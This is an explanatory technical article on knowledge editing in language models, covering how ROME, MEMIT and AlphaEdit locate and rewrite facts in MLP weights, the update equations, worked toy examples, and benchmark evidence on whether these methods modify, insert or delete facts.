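# What locate-then-edit methods presuppose when they change, add or delete a fact in a language model

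## What is the difference between changing, adding and deleting a fact in a language model?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it picks up facts as it learns to do this. For example, GPT-2 XL continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Some of these facts go out of date, some were wrong from the start, and some, such as a private person's address, should never appear in an answer. Retraining the model is slow and expensive, so knowledge editing methods instead change single facts in a finished model and try to leave everything else as it was.

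An edit can change a fact, add one or delete one. The best-known editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, have a reputation for overwriting facts, which suggests that they need something to overwrite and would be poor at adding or deleting facts. To judge whether this is true, we need some idea of what it means for a model to have a fact.

### How a model produces a fact

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vectors one layer at a time. The vector at one token's position after one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

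Each layer adds two things to a hidden state. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the position of "downtown" can draw on "Space Needle". The MLP layer, also called the feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. In the notation that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) use in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the paper that introduced ROME, the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

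$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}, \qquad m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{fc}\,\gamma\!\left(a_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)}\right)\right)$$

Here $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ is the contribution of the MLP layer. The MLP layer rescales its input ($\gamma$), multiplies it by a matrix $W_{fc}$, suppresses the negative numbers in the result ($\sigma$), and multiplies what remains by a second matrix $W_{proj}$. The entries of matrices like these are the model's weights.

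Many researchers read the MLP layer as a memory, in which the vector that reaches the second matrix is a key and the vector that comes out is the value stored under it. At the last token of a subject's name, the key stands for the subject, and the value carries the information the model retrieves about it. Meng and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis and supported it with experiments. However, *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) cites work arguing that MLP neurons do not "store" facts in any conventional sense.

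Researchers write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object. The example above becomes (Space Needle, is in, Seattle).

### Three operations on a triple

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, distinguish modification, which replaces the object of a fact the model already has, from insertion, which they call injection and which adds a fact the model lacks. Insertion fills an empty slot when a relation allows only one object, such as date of birth, and adds to a list when it allows several, such as sibling. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindBridge*, also write the single-object case as filling an empty slot. Zhang and colleagues define all three operations for any piece of knowledge $k$: insertion is $\{\emptyset\} \to \{k\}$, modification is $\{k\} \to \{k'\}$, and erasure, or deletion, is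 $\{k\} \to \{\emptyset\}$.

| Operation | Before the edit | After the edit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modification | $(s, r, o)$ | $(s, r, o^*)$ | Lionel Messi's team goes from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami |
| Insertion, one object | $(s, r, \emptyset)$ | $(s, r, o^*)$ | A person's date of birth, where the model had none |
| Insertion, several objects | $(s, r, \{o_1, \dots, o_n\})$ | $(s, r, \{o_1, \dots, o_n, o^*\})$ | One more sibling for someone whose other siblings the model can name |
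| Deletion | $(s, r, o)$ | $(s, r, \emptyset)$ | John Smith's address, with nothing in its place |

The empty slot is an idealisation. A language model gives some probability to every token, so it still answers a question about an unknown person's birthday with a date, or at least some words. No output corresponds to $\emptyset$, so a researcher has to use wrong or inconsistent answers as evidence that the fact is missing.

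This problem affects deletion most. Zhang and colleagues count a deletion as successful if the model answers "I don't know" to a question it used to answer. This answer is a refusal target, a new object that the editor writes in. By the definitions above, changing "1234 Oak Street" to "I don't know" is a modification with an unusual object, and passing the test does not show that the slot is empty.

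### Three kinds of insertion

Insertion itself covers three situations that make quite different demands on an editor.

Suppose a model always places the Space Needle in Seattle but gives a different year each time someone asks when it opened. Inserting (Space Needle, opened in, 1962) adds a new relation to a subject the model already has facts about. If the model instead answered "1972" every time, the same edit would be a modification, because it would replace an existing but wrong object.

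Adding an object to a relation that already has some differs from filling an empty slot, because the existing objects must be preserved. Cohen and colleagues, for example, edit a model to give the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and then check that it still names his actual sister, Tyka Nelson. If the model held no sibling of Prince, there would be nothing to preserve. Editing methods usually receive one target object, with no indication of whether it should replace the existing objects or be added to them. *SetKE* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Roman Empire, which lay in both Europe and Asia. An edit meant to change Europe to Africa may change Asia to Africa too. Wei and colleagues ran ROME, MEMIT and a third editor, MEND, on 500 ordinary triples and 500 that shared elements with other triples, all from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact benchmark.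 Scores were lower on the overlapping triples in almost every comparison. However, by Wei and colleagues' own count, only 315 of 10,000 CounterFact triples share both subject and relation with another, so many of the 500 probably overlapped in some other way, which makes the experiment weaker evidence about extra objects than it first appears.

The remaining kind concerns a subject that was absent from the model's training text. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) uses an invented "Glibberthorn plant". A triple such as (Glibberthorn plant, grows in, Peru) has neither an old object nor an old subject. The model still splits the name into tokens and computes a hidden state for each, so a key exists, but it may not pick out only this plant. Real cases arise whenever something new appears after training ends, and *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* (2023) studies how well models learn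 about such entities from a definition. Here too, whether a subject counts as unknown depends on the model. A company founded last year is an unknown subject for a model whose training text stops earlier, while a later model's training text may cover the company and lack only the name of its new director.

### Finding out what the model held

Whether an edit changes, adds or deletes a fact depends on what the model already stores, so researchers have to test for that first. The simplest test uses a single prompt. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) counts a triple as stored if the model predicts the object from a prompt that gives the subject and relation. A single prompt is unreliable because the model may answer differently when the question is reworded, so *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter without Harming LLM?* (2025) varies the worked examples that precede the question. It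 labels a fact HighlyKnown if the model answers correctly every time, MaybeKnown if it sometimes does, and Unknown if it never does. *Do I Know This Entity?* similarly sorts whole subjects, for example by asking about a sports player's birthplace, birth date and teams.

Other researchers rely on proxies. Cohen and colleagues took facts that had changed in the database Wikidata within 250 days after July 2022 and treated them as insertions for models trained earlier. They chose popular subjects for part of their modification set, because models often store nothing about obscure ones. But dates are a rough guide. Messi's move to Inter Miami is recent, but an older model already stores his previous club as his team, so the edit is a modification.

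Even careful questioning can miss knowledge that a model has. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge of a fact as the share of answer pairs, one correct and one plausible but wrong, in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a simple classifier that reads its hidden states. Over about 1,700 questions and three models of seven to nine billion parameters, classifier scores showed more knowledge than output probabilities. The relative gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Strictly speaking, an edit that adds such a fact does not insert anything new.

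Concealment raises the same difficulty for deletion, because output alone cannot show whether a model is hiding a fact or no longer has it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that takes a question with candidate answers and reads from the internal states which candidate the model recognises as correct. On eight models, it recovered the recognised answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, against 0.28 to 0.40 for items the models did not know. Recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer, but fell to the level of an unknown item after unlearning removed the fact.

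Whether an edit counts as changing a fact or adding one can depend on how we test what the model knew beforehand. Each of the 21,919 records in the CounterFact benchmark pairs a true object with a false one that the editor must install. Before any edit, GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, gave the false object the higher probability in only 16.3% of the cases Meng and colleagues tried. Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, tested instead whether the model knew the original statement. GPT-J did in only 8% of CounterFact edits, and Llama-2-7B-chat in 18%. The results probably differ because ranking "Seattle" above one particular wrong city takes much less knowledge than knowing that the answer is Seattle. By the stricter test, most CounterFact edits are insertions, so a good score on the benchmark is little evidence that a method can modify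 facts the model already knows.

Rosati and colleagues also compared the two groups and found that passages written by edited models reflected the new fact slightly less well after true modifications than after insertions. One would expect the reverse if editing methods needed an old fact to work on. The evidence from CounterFact is slim, since they sampled only 100 of its edits and few of those were true modifications. They also used zsRE, an older question-answering benchmark, where modifications made up 35% to 58% of the edits, depending on the model and the type of edit.

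### Measuring an edit

Almost all of this work uses three measures. Suppose an edit changes the Space Needle's location to Paris. Efficacy is whether the model now answers "Paris" to the prompt used for the edit. Paraphrase accuracy is whether it still does so when the prompt is reworded. Specificity is whether unrelated facts stay the same, for instance whether the model still places other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. Zhang and colleagues call specificity "locality", while *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) uses "locality" to mean that the edit changes only a small part of the weights.

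The scoring rule also varies, and one common rule presupposes an old fact. On CounterFact, Meng and colleagues count an edit as effective when the new object becomes more probable than the old one, $P[o^*] > P[o^c]$, where $o^c$ is the true object. An insertion into an empty slot has no $o^c$ to compare against, so one has to check whether $o^*$ is the model's top answer, as they do on zsRE. That test is harder to pass because a new object can become more probable than the old one while a third object remains more probable than both.

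Good scores on short prompts can also overstate how well an editing method works. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier results in which edits succeeded less often when people asked natural questions and let the model answer freely than they did on the edited prompt. None of the three measures tests whether the old fact is still somewhere in the weights.

### What "needing a fact to overwrite" could mean

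Editing methods differ in where they put the new fact. A locate-then-edit method, such as ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) or MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), picks the MLP layers that seem to store facts and computes a change to their weights. A side-memory method, such as SERAC, GRACE or WISE, stores edits beside the original weights and determines for each query whether to use them. An in-context method, such as IKE, puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

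The suspicion about existing facts concerns locate-then-edit methods, which are described both as adding facts and as replacing them. According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), they edit weights to "insert or alter knowledge". According to *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), they "selectively overwrite specific factual associations". Meng and colleagues combine both ideas when they speak of inserting a new triple in place of the current one. The word "overwrite" implies three separate claims.

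1. The method needs an old fact. It can write $o^*$ only where the model already has some object for that subject and relation. If so, it should fail at every insertion into an empty slot, including the Space Needle's opening year.
2. The method needs a usable representation of the subject. It can do without an old object, but it needs a key that reliably stands for the subject. If so, the opening year should go in without trouble, and the Glibberthorn plant should cause problems.
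3. The method destroys the old fact. Once Paris is in, Seattle is gone from the weights. If so, writing in a refusal target might amount to real deletion. If not, the old answer could come back, and *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) cites earlier work in which edited models did slip back to earlier answers under interference.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. An editing method might not need an old fact to work, yet still erase one if it exists. Or it might work only if the model already stores a lot of information about the subject, yet add the new object without removing the old one.

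## How do ROME and MEMIT write a fact into the weights?

Whether an edit needs an old fact depends on the inputs used to compute it. To develop ROME, Meng and colleagues looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL recalls facts and chose one of them for all later edits. For each new fact, ROME computes a key for the subject and a value for the new object, then changes one matrix in that layer so that the key returns the value. MEMIT and a later method, AlphaEdit, follow the same plan but compute the change to the weights differently.

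### Finding the layer

Meng and colleagues chose the layer by causal tracing. This test scrambles the subject's name, restores one piece of the computation and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers. It runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the token vectors, so little information about the landmark survives, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. In the restored run, they add noise again but put back one hidden state from the clean run, at one token and one layer, and let the computation continue. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that hidden state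 carried much of the information needed to predict it.

Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the correct object in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}[o]$ its probability in the run that restores the hidden state $h$. The total effect of the noise (TE) and the indirect effect of $h$ (IE) are

$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \text{IE} = P_{*,h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

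Over 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability of the correct object from 27% to just over 8%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the loss. Restoring hidden states at the end of the prompt also had a large effect in the last layers, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them.

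To find out which part of a layer was responsible, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of the MLP layers and of attention separately. Restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. The MLP outputs then recovered up to 6.6 points on average, against 1.6 for attention at the last subject token. In a further test, they restored a hidden state but kept the MLP outputs at that token corrupted. Hidden states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs, which suggests that the MLP layers in between retrieve the fact.

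The need to restore ten layers at once suggests that a fact builds up over many layers, but ROME edits only one. To reconcile the two, Meng and colleagues conjecture that the middle layers add their outputs together, so any one of them could hold the whole fact. The averages also hide exceptions. ROME always edits at the last token of the name, but the decisive token was "Windows" for "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" for "Mitsubishi Electric".

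GPT-2 XL completes all 1,000 of the traced facts correctly, which was a requirement because tracing works by disrupting a correct answer and then restoring it. But ROME uses tracing only to pick a layer. It edits layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, the centre of the MLP effect, for every fact, so it doesn't need to trace the fact it is about to change.

Meng and colleagues tried edits at different layers and tokens, and found that the edits carried over to rewordings best at about this layer and at the end of the subject's name. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that depth mattered in GPT-J. Paraphrase accuracy was 99.5% for edits at layer 5 and 73.0% at layer 20, though they also cite work in which depth had little effect on efficacy.

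### The matrix as a memory

ROME edits $W_{proj}$, written $W$ from here on, and treats it as a linear associative memory: multiplying $W$ by a key gives its value. With all the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and their values as the columns of $V$, this becomes

$$WK \approx V$$

The match is only approximate because there are too many keys. A linear memory can give freely chosen values to at most as many keys as there are numbers in each key, and a key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 numbers (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024, *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*). ROME therefore assumes that training has left $W$ as the least-squares solution, the matrix that minimizes the total squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$.

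Nobody can list the keys and values of a trained model, but the calculation requires only the matrix $C = KK^T$, which records how strongly the entries of the keys vary together. Meng and colleagues estimate it, up to a constant factor, from 100,000 keys collected while the model processes Wikipedia articles. The sample covers every kind of token, so most of these keys do not represent the subject of any fact.

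### Computing the key and the value

The vector that reaches $W$ at the end of "Space Needle" changes with the words before it. ROME therefore averages over several contexts:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject's name, $x_j$ is a random prefix generated by the model, and $k(x_j + s)$ is the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of the name when $x_j$ comes before it. The main description uses $N = 50$ prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, while the implementation notes give 20. Without prefixes, ROME's overall score on CounterFact falls from 89.2 to 86.1.

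The key does not depend on the relation. These models process text from left to right, so the words after "Space Needle" cannot affect the vector at "Needle", and an edit to the tower's city would use the same key as an edit to its opening year. An edit also works in only one direction. Changing the city the model gives for the Space Needle does not change which landmark it names for Seattle, so changing both takes two edits.

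The value has to make the model answer "Paris". ROME finds it by trial and improvement, leaving the weights alone for the moment. It replaces the output of the MLP layer at the last subject token with a vector $z$, checks the model's predictions, and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent for at most 20 steps. The chosen value $v_*$ is the $z$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z[o^* \mid x_j + p] \; + \; D_{KL}\big(P_z[x \mid p'] \,\big\|\, P[x \mid p']\big)$$

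$P_z$ is the model's probabilities when $z$ is in place, and $P$ is those of the unchanged model. The left-hand term is small when the new object $o^*$ is likely after the prompt $p$, again with random prefixes. The right-hand term measures how far the predicted continuations of the prompt $p'$, "Space Needle is a", have moved from the original ones. This term is included because $z$ replaces everything the layer contributes about the subject, so a vector chosen only to produce "Paris" might stop the model from describing the Space Needle as a tower.

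This safeguard against what Meng and colleagues call "essence drift" does not always work. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL described the game as something Microsoft used as a standard for Office.

The old object, "Seattle", does not appear in either term. It becomes less likely only because the probabilities must add up to one, so raising the probability of "Paris" leaves less for everything else.

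### Changing the matrix

ROME now needs a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise disturbs the memory as little as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The usual way to minimise something under a condition is to introduce an extra unknown, a Lagrange multiplier, here the vector $\Lambda$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$. The original matrix is a least-squares solution, so it satisfies $WKK^T = VK^T$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^T$. Multiplying by the inverse of $C$, and then using the condition $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ to work out $\Lambda$, gives the update:

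$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The difference $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the target value for the subject and the value the matrix returns now. The row vector $(C^{-1}k_*)^T$ determines how much of the correction each key receives, and the denominator scales the result so that $k_*$ receives the full correction. The change is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix, which gives ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) its name.

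Only $Wk_*$ depends on what the model previously returned for this subject. But a matrix returns some vector for every key, whether or not that vector leads the model to a particular city, so the formula includes no test for an old fact.

A memory with two keys and one-number values shows the arithmetic. Let $W = [5, 3]$, with the stored keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The first key returns 5 and the second returns 3, and $C$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged. To change the first answer to 8, set $k_* = (1,0)$ and $v_* = 8$. The gap is $8 - 5 = 3$ and the denominator is 1, so $\Lambda = 3$ and

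$$\hat{W} = [5, 3] + 3 \times [1, 0] = [8, 3]$$

The memory now returns 8 for the key $(1,0)$ and still returns 3 for $(0,1)$. If it had originally returned 0 for the first key, the gap would have been 8 and the result would have been the same.

The example is too tidy to show what $C$ does, because its two keys have nothing in common. Suppose instead that the stored keys are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, for which $W = [5, 3]$ returns 5 and 8, and that we want to change the 5 to 7. Adding 2 to the first entry would give $[7, 3]$, which also changes the other answer from 8 to 10. With these keys, however, $C^{-1}k_* = (1,-1)$, so ROME adds $2 \times [1,-1]$ and gets $[7, 1]$. The key $(1,0)$ returns 7 and $(1,1)$ still returns 8. In a real model there are far too many keys for every other answer to stay exactly the same, and $C$ only keeps the total error small. In general, the output for another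 key $k$ changes by

$$(v_* - Wk_*) \cdot \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

so the subjects most at risk from an edit are those whose keys resemble the edited one.

### The test sets and ROME's scores

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on two sets of facts. The older one, zsRE, consists of questions with true answers, such as the year in which the Swiss tank Panzer 58 entered service. The edit installs the correct answer. Each record also has a reworded question and a random unrelated question. On 10,000 records, GPT-2 XL gave the right answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% after ROME. Accuracy on the unrelated questions stayed at 24.2%, but this measure is weak, because an edit is most likely to damage facts about similar subjects and a random question rarely concerns one. ROME did well on the reworded questions but scored below a version of MEND that Meng and colleagues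 had trained on zsRE. MEND is an editor that uses a second neural network to predict weight changes.

CounterFact is designed to be a harder test. Its facts come from ParaRel, an existing collection of triples with several phrasings for each relation, and every subject and object has an entry in Wikidata. CounterFact pairs each true triple with a false object that ParaRel lists for the same relation, so a city is replaced by another city, for example. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. To test specificity, CounterFact also includes other subjects from Wikidata with the same true object, such as the Turkish Historical Society, whose headquarters should stay in Ankara. The set covers 20,391 subjects but only 749 different objects.

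CounterFact's subjects all have Wikidata entries and none is invented, so the benchmark cannot test an edit about a made-up subject such as the Glibberthorn plant. But a Wikidata entry does not mean that a model knows the subject, and GPT-J did not know most of the original facts that Rosati and colleagues tested.

ROME's original CounterFact scores are percentages, measured on 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J, with one edit at a time. Fine-tuning here means ordinary training of a single layer on the new fact.

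| Model and editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase accuracy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Getting a model to repeat a new fact is evidently easy, and ROME stood out because it left neighbouring facts mostly intact. Its edits also affected free text. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that Loch Lomond was nearby. Fifteen volunteers compared passages about 50 edited facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to find ROME's text consistent with the new fact than text from constrained fine-tuning, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

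These numbers are from 2022, and they overstate how well the method works, because CounterFact only requires the model to give the new object a higher probability than the old one. Many other tests of editing use teacher forcing, which *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* describes as feeding the correct answer to the model along with the question and checking its prediction for each token. If the answer is "Inter Miami", the model is given "Inter" before it has to predict "Miami". *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared this with letting models generate their own answers, and every editing method scored lower without teacher forcing.

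The model also has trouble combining a fact written into a single layer with other facts. He et al. edited layer 5 of GPT-J and asked questions that require two facts in a row, such as the country of the world's tallest building. When they edited the first fact, the model gave the new answer to a direct question 92.5% of the time but answered only 28.3% of the two-step questions correctly. When they edited the second fact, two-step accuracy was 3.9%. They argue that the model looks up the second fact in later layers, after the edited one. Writing the same fact into six layers raised average two-step accuracy across the two cases from 16.1% to 31.6%, but specificity on CounterFact fell from 76.3% to 17.0%.

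### A fault in the original code

ROME soon became known for breaking models, sometimes with a single edit, after which the model repeated one word over and over. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced this to the released code, which departed from the published formula by using the averaged key $k_*$ in some places and the key from the plain prompt, without prefixes, in others.

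The denominator, $k_*^T C^{-1} k_*$, is always positive when the same key is on both sides, but the mistake puts two different keys there, so it can come close to zero and make the update enormous. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) found that the two keys differ sharply in exactly the cases where the model collapses, which occur when the subject is the first thing in the input. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, which normally have an extra token at the start, did not collapse until the researchers removed that token.

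Using the averaged key throughout solved most of this. After 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J, the original program had an efficacy of 62.4% and the corrected one 97.9%. ROME's failures after many edits in older comparisons may therefore be due more to the program than to the method.

### MEMIT: many facts at once

ROME's formula handles one key at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which is designed to write thousands of facts together. Each batch of edits may contain only one object for each subject and relation, so it cannot give someone two new siblings.

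MEMIT drops the requirement that each new key must return exactly its new value. It adds the errors on the new facts to the errors on the old ones and minimises the sum:

$$\|\hat{W}K_0 - M_0\|^2 + \|\hat{W}K_1 - M_1\|^2$$

$K_0$ and $M_0$ hold the existing keys and values, and $K_1$ and $M_1$ hold the new ones. The solution is $\hat{W} = W + \Delta$, with

$$\Delta = RK_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - WK_1$$

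Each column of $R$ is the wanted value minus the current value for one fact, like $v_* - Wk_*$ in ROME. $C_0$, which has the same role as $C$ in ROME, is the average of $kk^T$ over sampled keys, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that sets the weight of the old memories. A typical $\lambda$ is 15,000, which is equivalent to weighing the new facts against 15,000 old keys. A higher $\lambda$ protects other facts better but makes the edits less effective.

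In the toy memory, with $C_0$ equal to the identity matrix, the same request to change 5 to 8 gives $\Delta = [1.5, 0]$, so the first answer becomes 6.5. This is halfway between 5 and 8 because the old pair, in which $(1,0)$ returns 5, still counts as much as the new one. If $C_0$ were a tenth as large, the answer would be about 7.7. The edited answer is therefore biased toward whatever the matrix returned for the subject before the edit.

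MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8, the range where tracing gave the MLP layers the largest role. For each fact, it first finds a target for the hidden state at the last subject token after layer 8, by gradient descent on the probability of the new object. It then works upwards from layer 3. If $z$ is the target, $h$ the current hidden state after layer 8, and $L$ the number of the last layer, layer $l$ receives the share

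$$\frac{z - h}{L - l + 1}$$

MEMIT thus assigns a sixth of the gap to layer 3, a fifth of what remains to layer 4, and so on, with layer 8 assigned the rest. It recomputes the hidden states after changing each layer, since each change affects all the layers above.

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli separated the two changes by running MEMIT on a single layer. With one edit at a time, its results were nearly identical to those of a corrected ROME, and both had an overall CounterFact score of 92.3 on GPT-J. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the two methods have the same goal, but ROME applies a strict condition and MEMIT a lenient one. They also derived a strict version that handles up to 10,000 facts together and performs much like MEMIT. In GPT-2 XL, spreading edits over layers helped only in batches of more than about a thousand. Spreading edits also introduces error into the weights, and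 *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025) proves an upper limit on this error that rises with the distance between layers and the batch size.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT reached 98.9% efficacy, 88.6% paraphrase accuracy and 73.7% specificity. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three, the same as guessing between two objects. The true gap is probably smaller, because this comparison predates the correction to ROME's code.

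Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues also tried MEMIT on facts that someone might really want to add. They wrote the results of the US elections of November 2022 into GPT-J, which predates them, with an efficacy of 100% and a paraphrase accuracy of 94%. In another trial they entered the constellations of 289 stars, and GPT-J's accuracy on them rose from 53% to 86%. Both trials must include insertions as well as modifications, which counts against the idea that the method needs an old fact, but the researchers did not report separately on politicians or stars about which GPT-J had no stored information.

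### AlphaEdit: protecting the other keys

In MEMIT, new and old facts compete within one sum, and the damage to the old ones accumulates as batches follow one another. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead restrict the update to directions that the preserved keys do not use. They multiply it by a projection matrix $P$ with the property that $PK_0 = 0$. It follows that

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

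so the preserved keys return the same values as before, however large $\Delta$ is. To obtain $P$, they split $K_0K_0^T$ into its eigenvectors, which are directions in the space of keys, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much the preserved keys use that direction. They keep the directions with eigenvalues near zero, put them side by side in a matrix $\hat{U}$, and set $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^T$.

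If the toy memory has to preserve the key $(0,1)$, $P$ keeps the first entry of any update and sets the second to zero, so an edit can change the 5 but not the 3.

For a single batch of edits, *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026) gives AlphaEdit's update in a form that is easy to compare with MEMIT's:

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^TP\,(\lambda I + K_1K_1^TP)^{-1}$$

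$I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ now only limits the size of the update. $C_0$ no longer appears because $P$ provides the protection. For later batches, Fang and colleagues add a term for the keys of earlier edits, so that new edits do not undo the earlier ones.

The protection is less complete than the equation suggests. Real eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat everything up to 0.01 as zero, and the preserved keys are only a sample. An edit can work only through the part of the subject's key that lies outside the preserved directions. If the toy memory had to preserve both of its keys, $P$ would be zero and no edit would be possible. A familiar subject is therefore no easier to edit, and it may be harder if its key closely resembles the preserved ones.

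Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100. AlphaEdit reached an efficacy of 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME. Its specificity was also higher, at 67.9% compared with about 50% for the other two, but the unedited model had scored 89.5%, so AlphaEdit still damaged many neighbouring facts. On GPT-J, MEMIT's efficacy was almost as good as AlphaEdit's, and the two differed mainly in specificity.

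Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same efficacy, paraphrase and specificity scores as the original AlphaEdit paper. They then edited up to 10,000 facts, and performance held until 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000. Results were also uneven on newer models, some of which arrange their MLP layers differently from the models Fang and colleagues wrote their code for. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit nevertheless remain the usual test cases for research on edited weights, including work on undoing edits, such as *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026).

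## Which steps of the method need the model to know the subject?

ROME's formulas don't use the fact's old object, so the program runs on any name, including one that never appeared in the model's training data. But a useful edit must also hold when the prompt is reworded and leave other facts unchanged, and some steps may achieve this better when the model knows the subject.

| Step | Needs an old object? | Needs the model to know the subject? | Basis |
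|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing, once per model | Yes, for the sample of traced facts | Usually, for that sample | Design of the test |
| Marking the subject in the prompt | No | No | Design of the method |
| Computing the key | No | No, but the key must be stable and distinct | Equations and experiments |
| Finding the value | No | Not to run, but one term assumes it | Equations; the effect on unknown names is an inference |
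| Changing the matrix | No | No | Equations |
| Using the value in later layers | No | Possibly | Inference from experiments on unedited models |

### Choosing the layer

Causal tracing needs facts that the model already gets right, and recent work has a similar requirement. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) compares the scores of a true and a false object, and keeps only facts for which the margin between them is large enough in the clean and noised runs.

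However, a model can answer correctly without knowing the subject. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) re-examined 1,209 CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which they describe as the basis of the original tracing results. They judged that 510 of the answers probably came from shortcuts, such as inferring a nationality from the form of a name, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorised.

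They then built separate sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. One set held popular facts that the model gave consistently across rewordings, with no sign of a shortcut. Another used invented people from a name generator, about whom the model still made confident predictions, and a third held guesses that changed with the wording. Tracing again pointed to the middle MLP layers for the popular facts, but to late MLP layers at the last token of the prompt for the invented people and the guesses. Meng and colleagues had found a similar case among their own traces. No MLP layers at the person's name were decisive, and GPT-2 XL seemed to infer from the word "performing" that the person played the piano.

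A model's answer about an invented name therefore probably does not come from the matrix that ROME changes. An edit would leave the source of that guess unchanged and add a stronger signal from the edited matrix. This is an inference, because Saynova and colleagues did not edit the models.

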